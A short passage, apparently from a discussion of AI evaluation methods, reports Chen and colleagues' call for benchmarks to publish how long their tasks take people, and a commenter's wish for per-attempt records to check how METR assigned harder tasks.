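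Chen and colleagues call for more benchmarks to publish how long their tasks take people, because the time-horizon method can't be extended to new kinds of work with benchmarks that lack these times. Records of individual attempts would be more useful than averages, especially if they included failures and each person's experience. ErnestScribbler needed such records to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.
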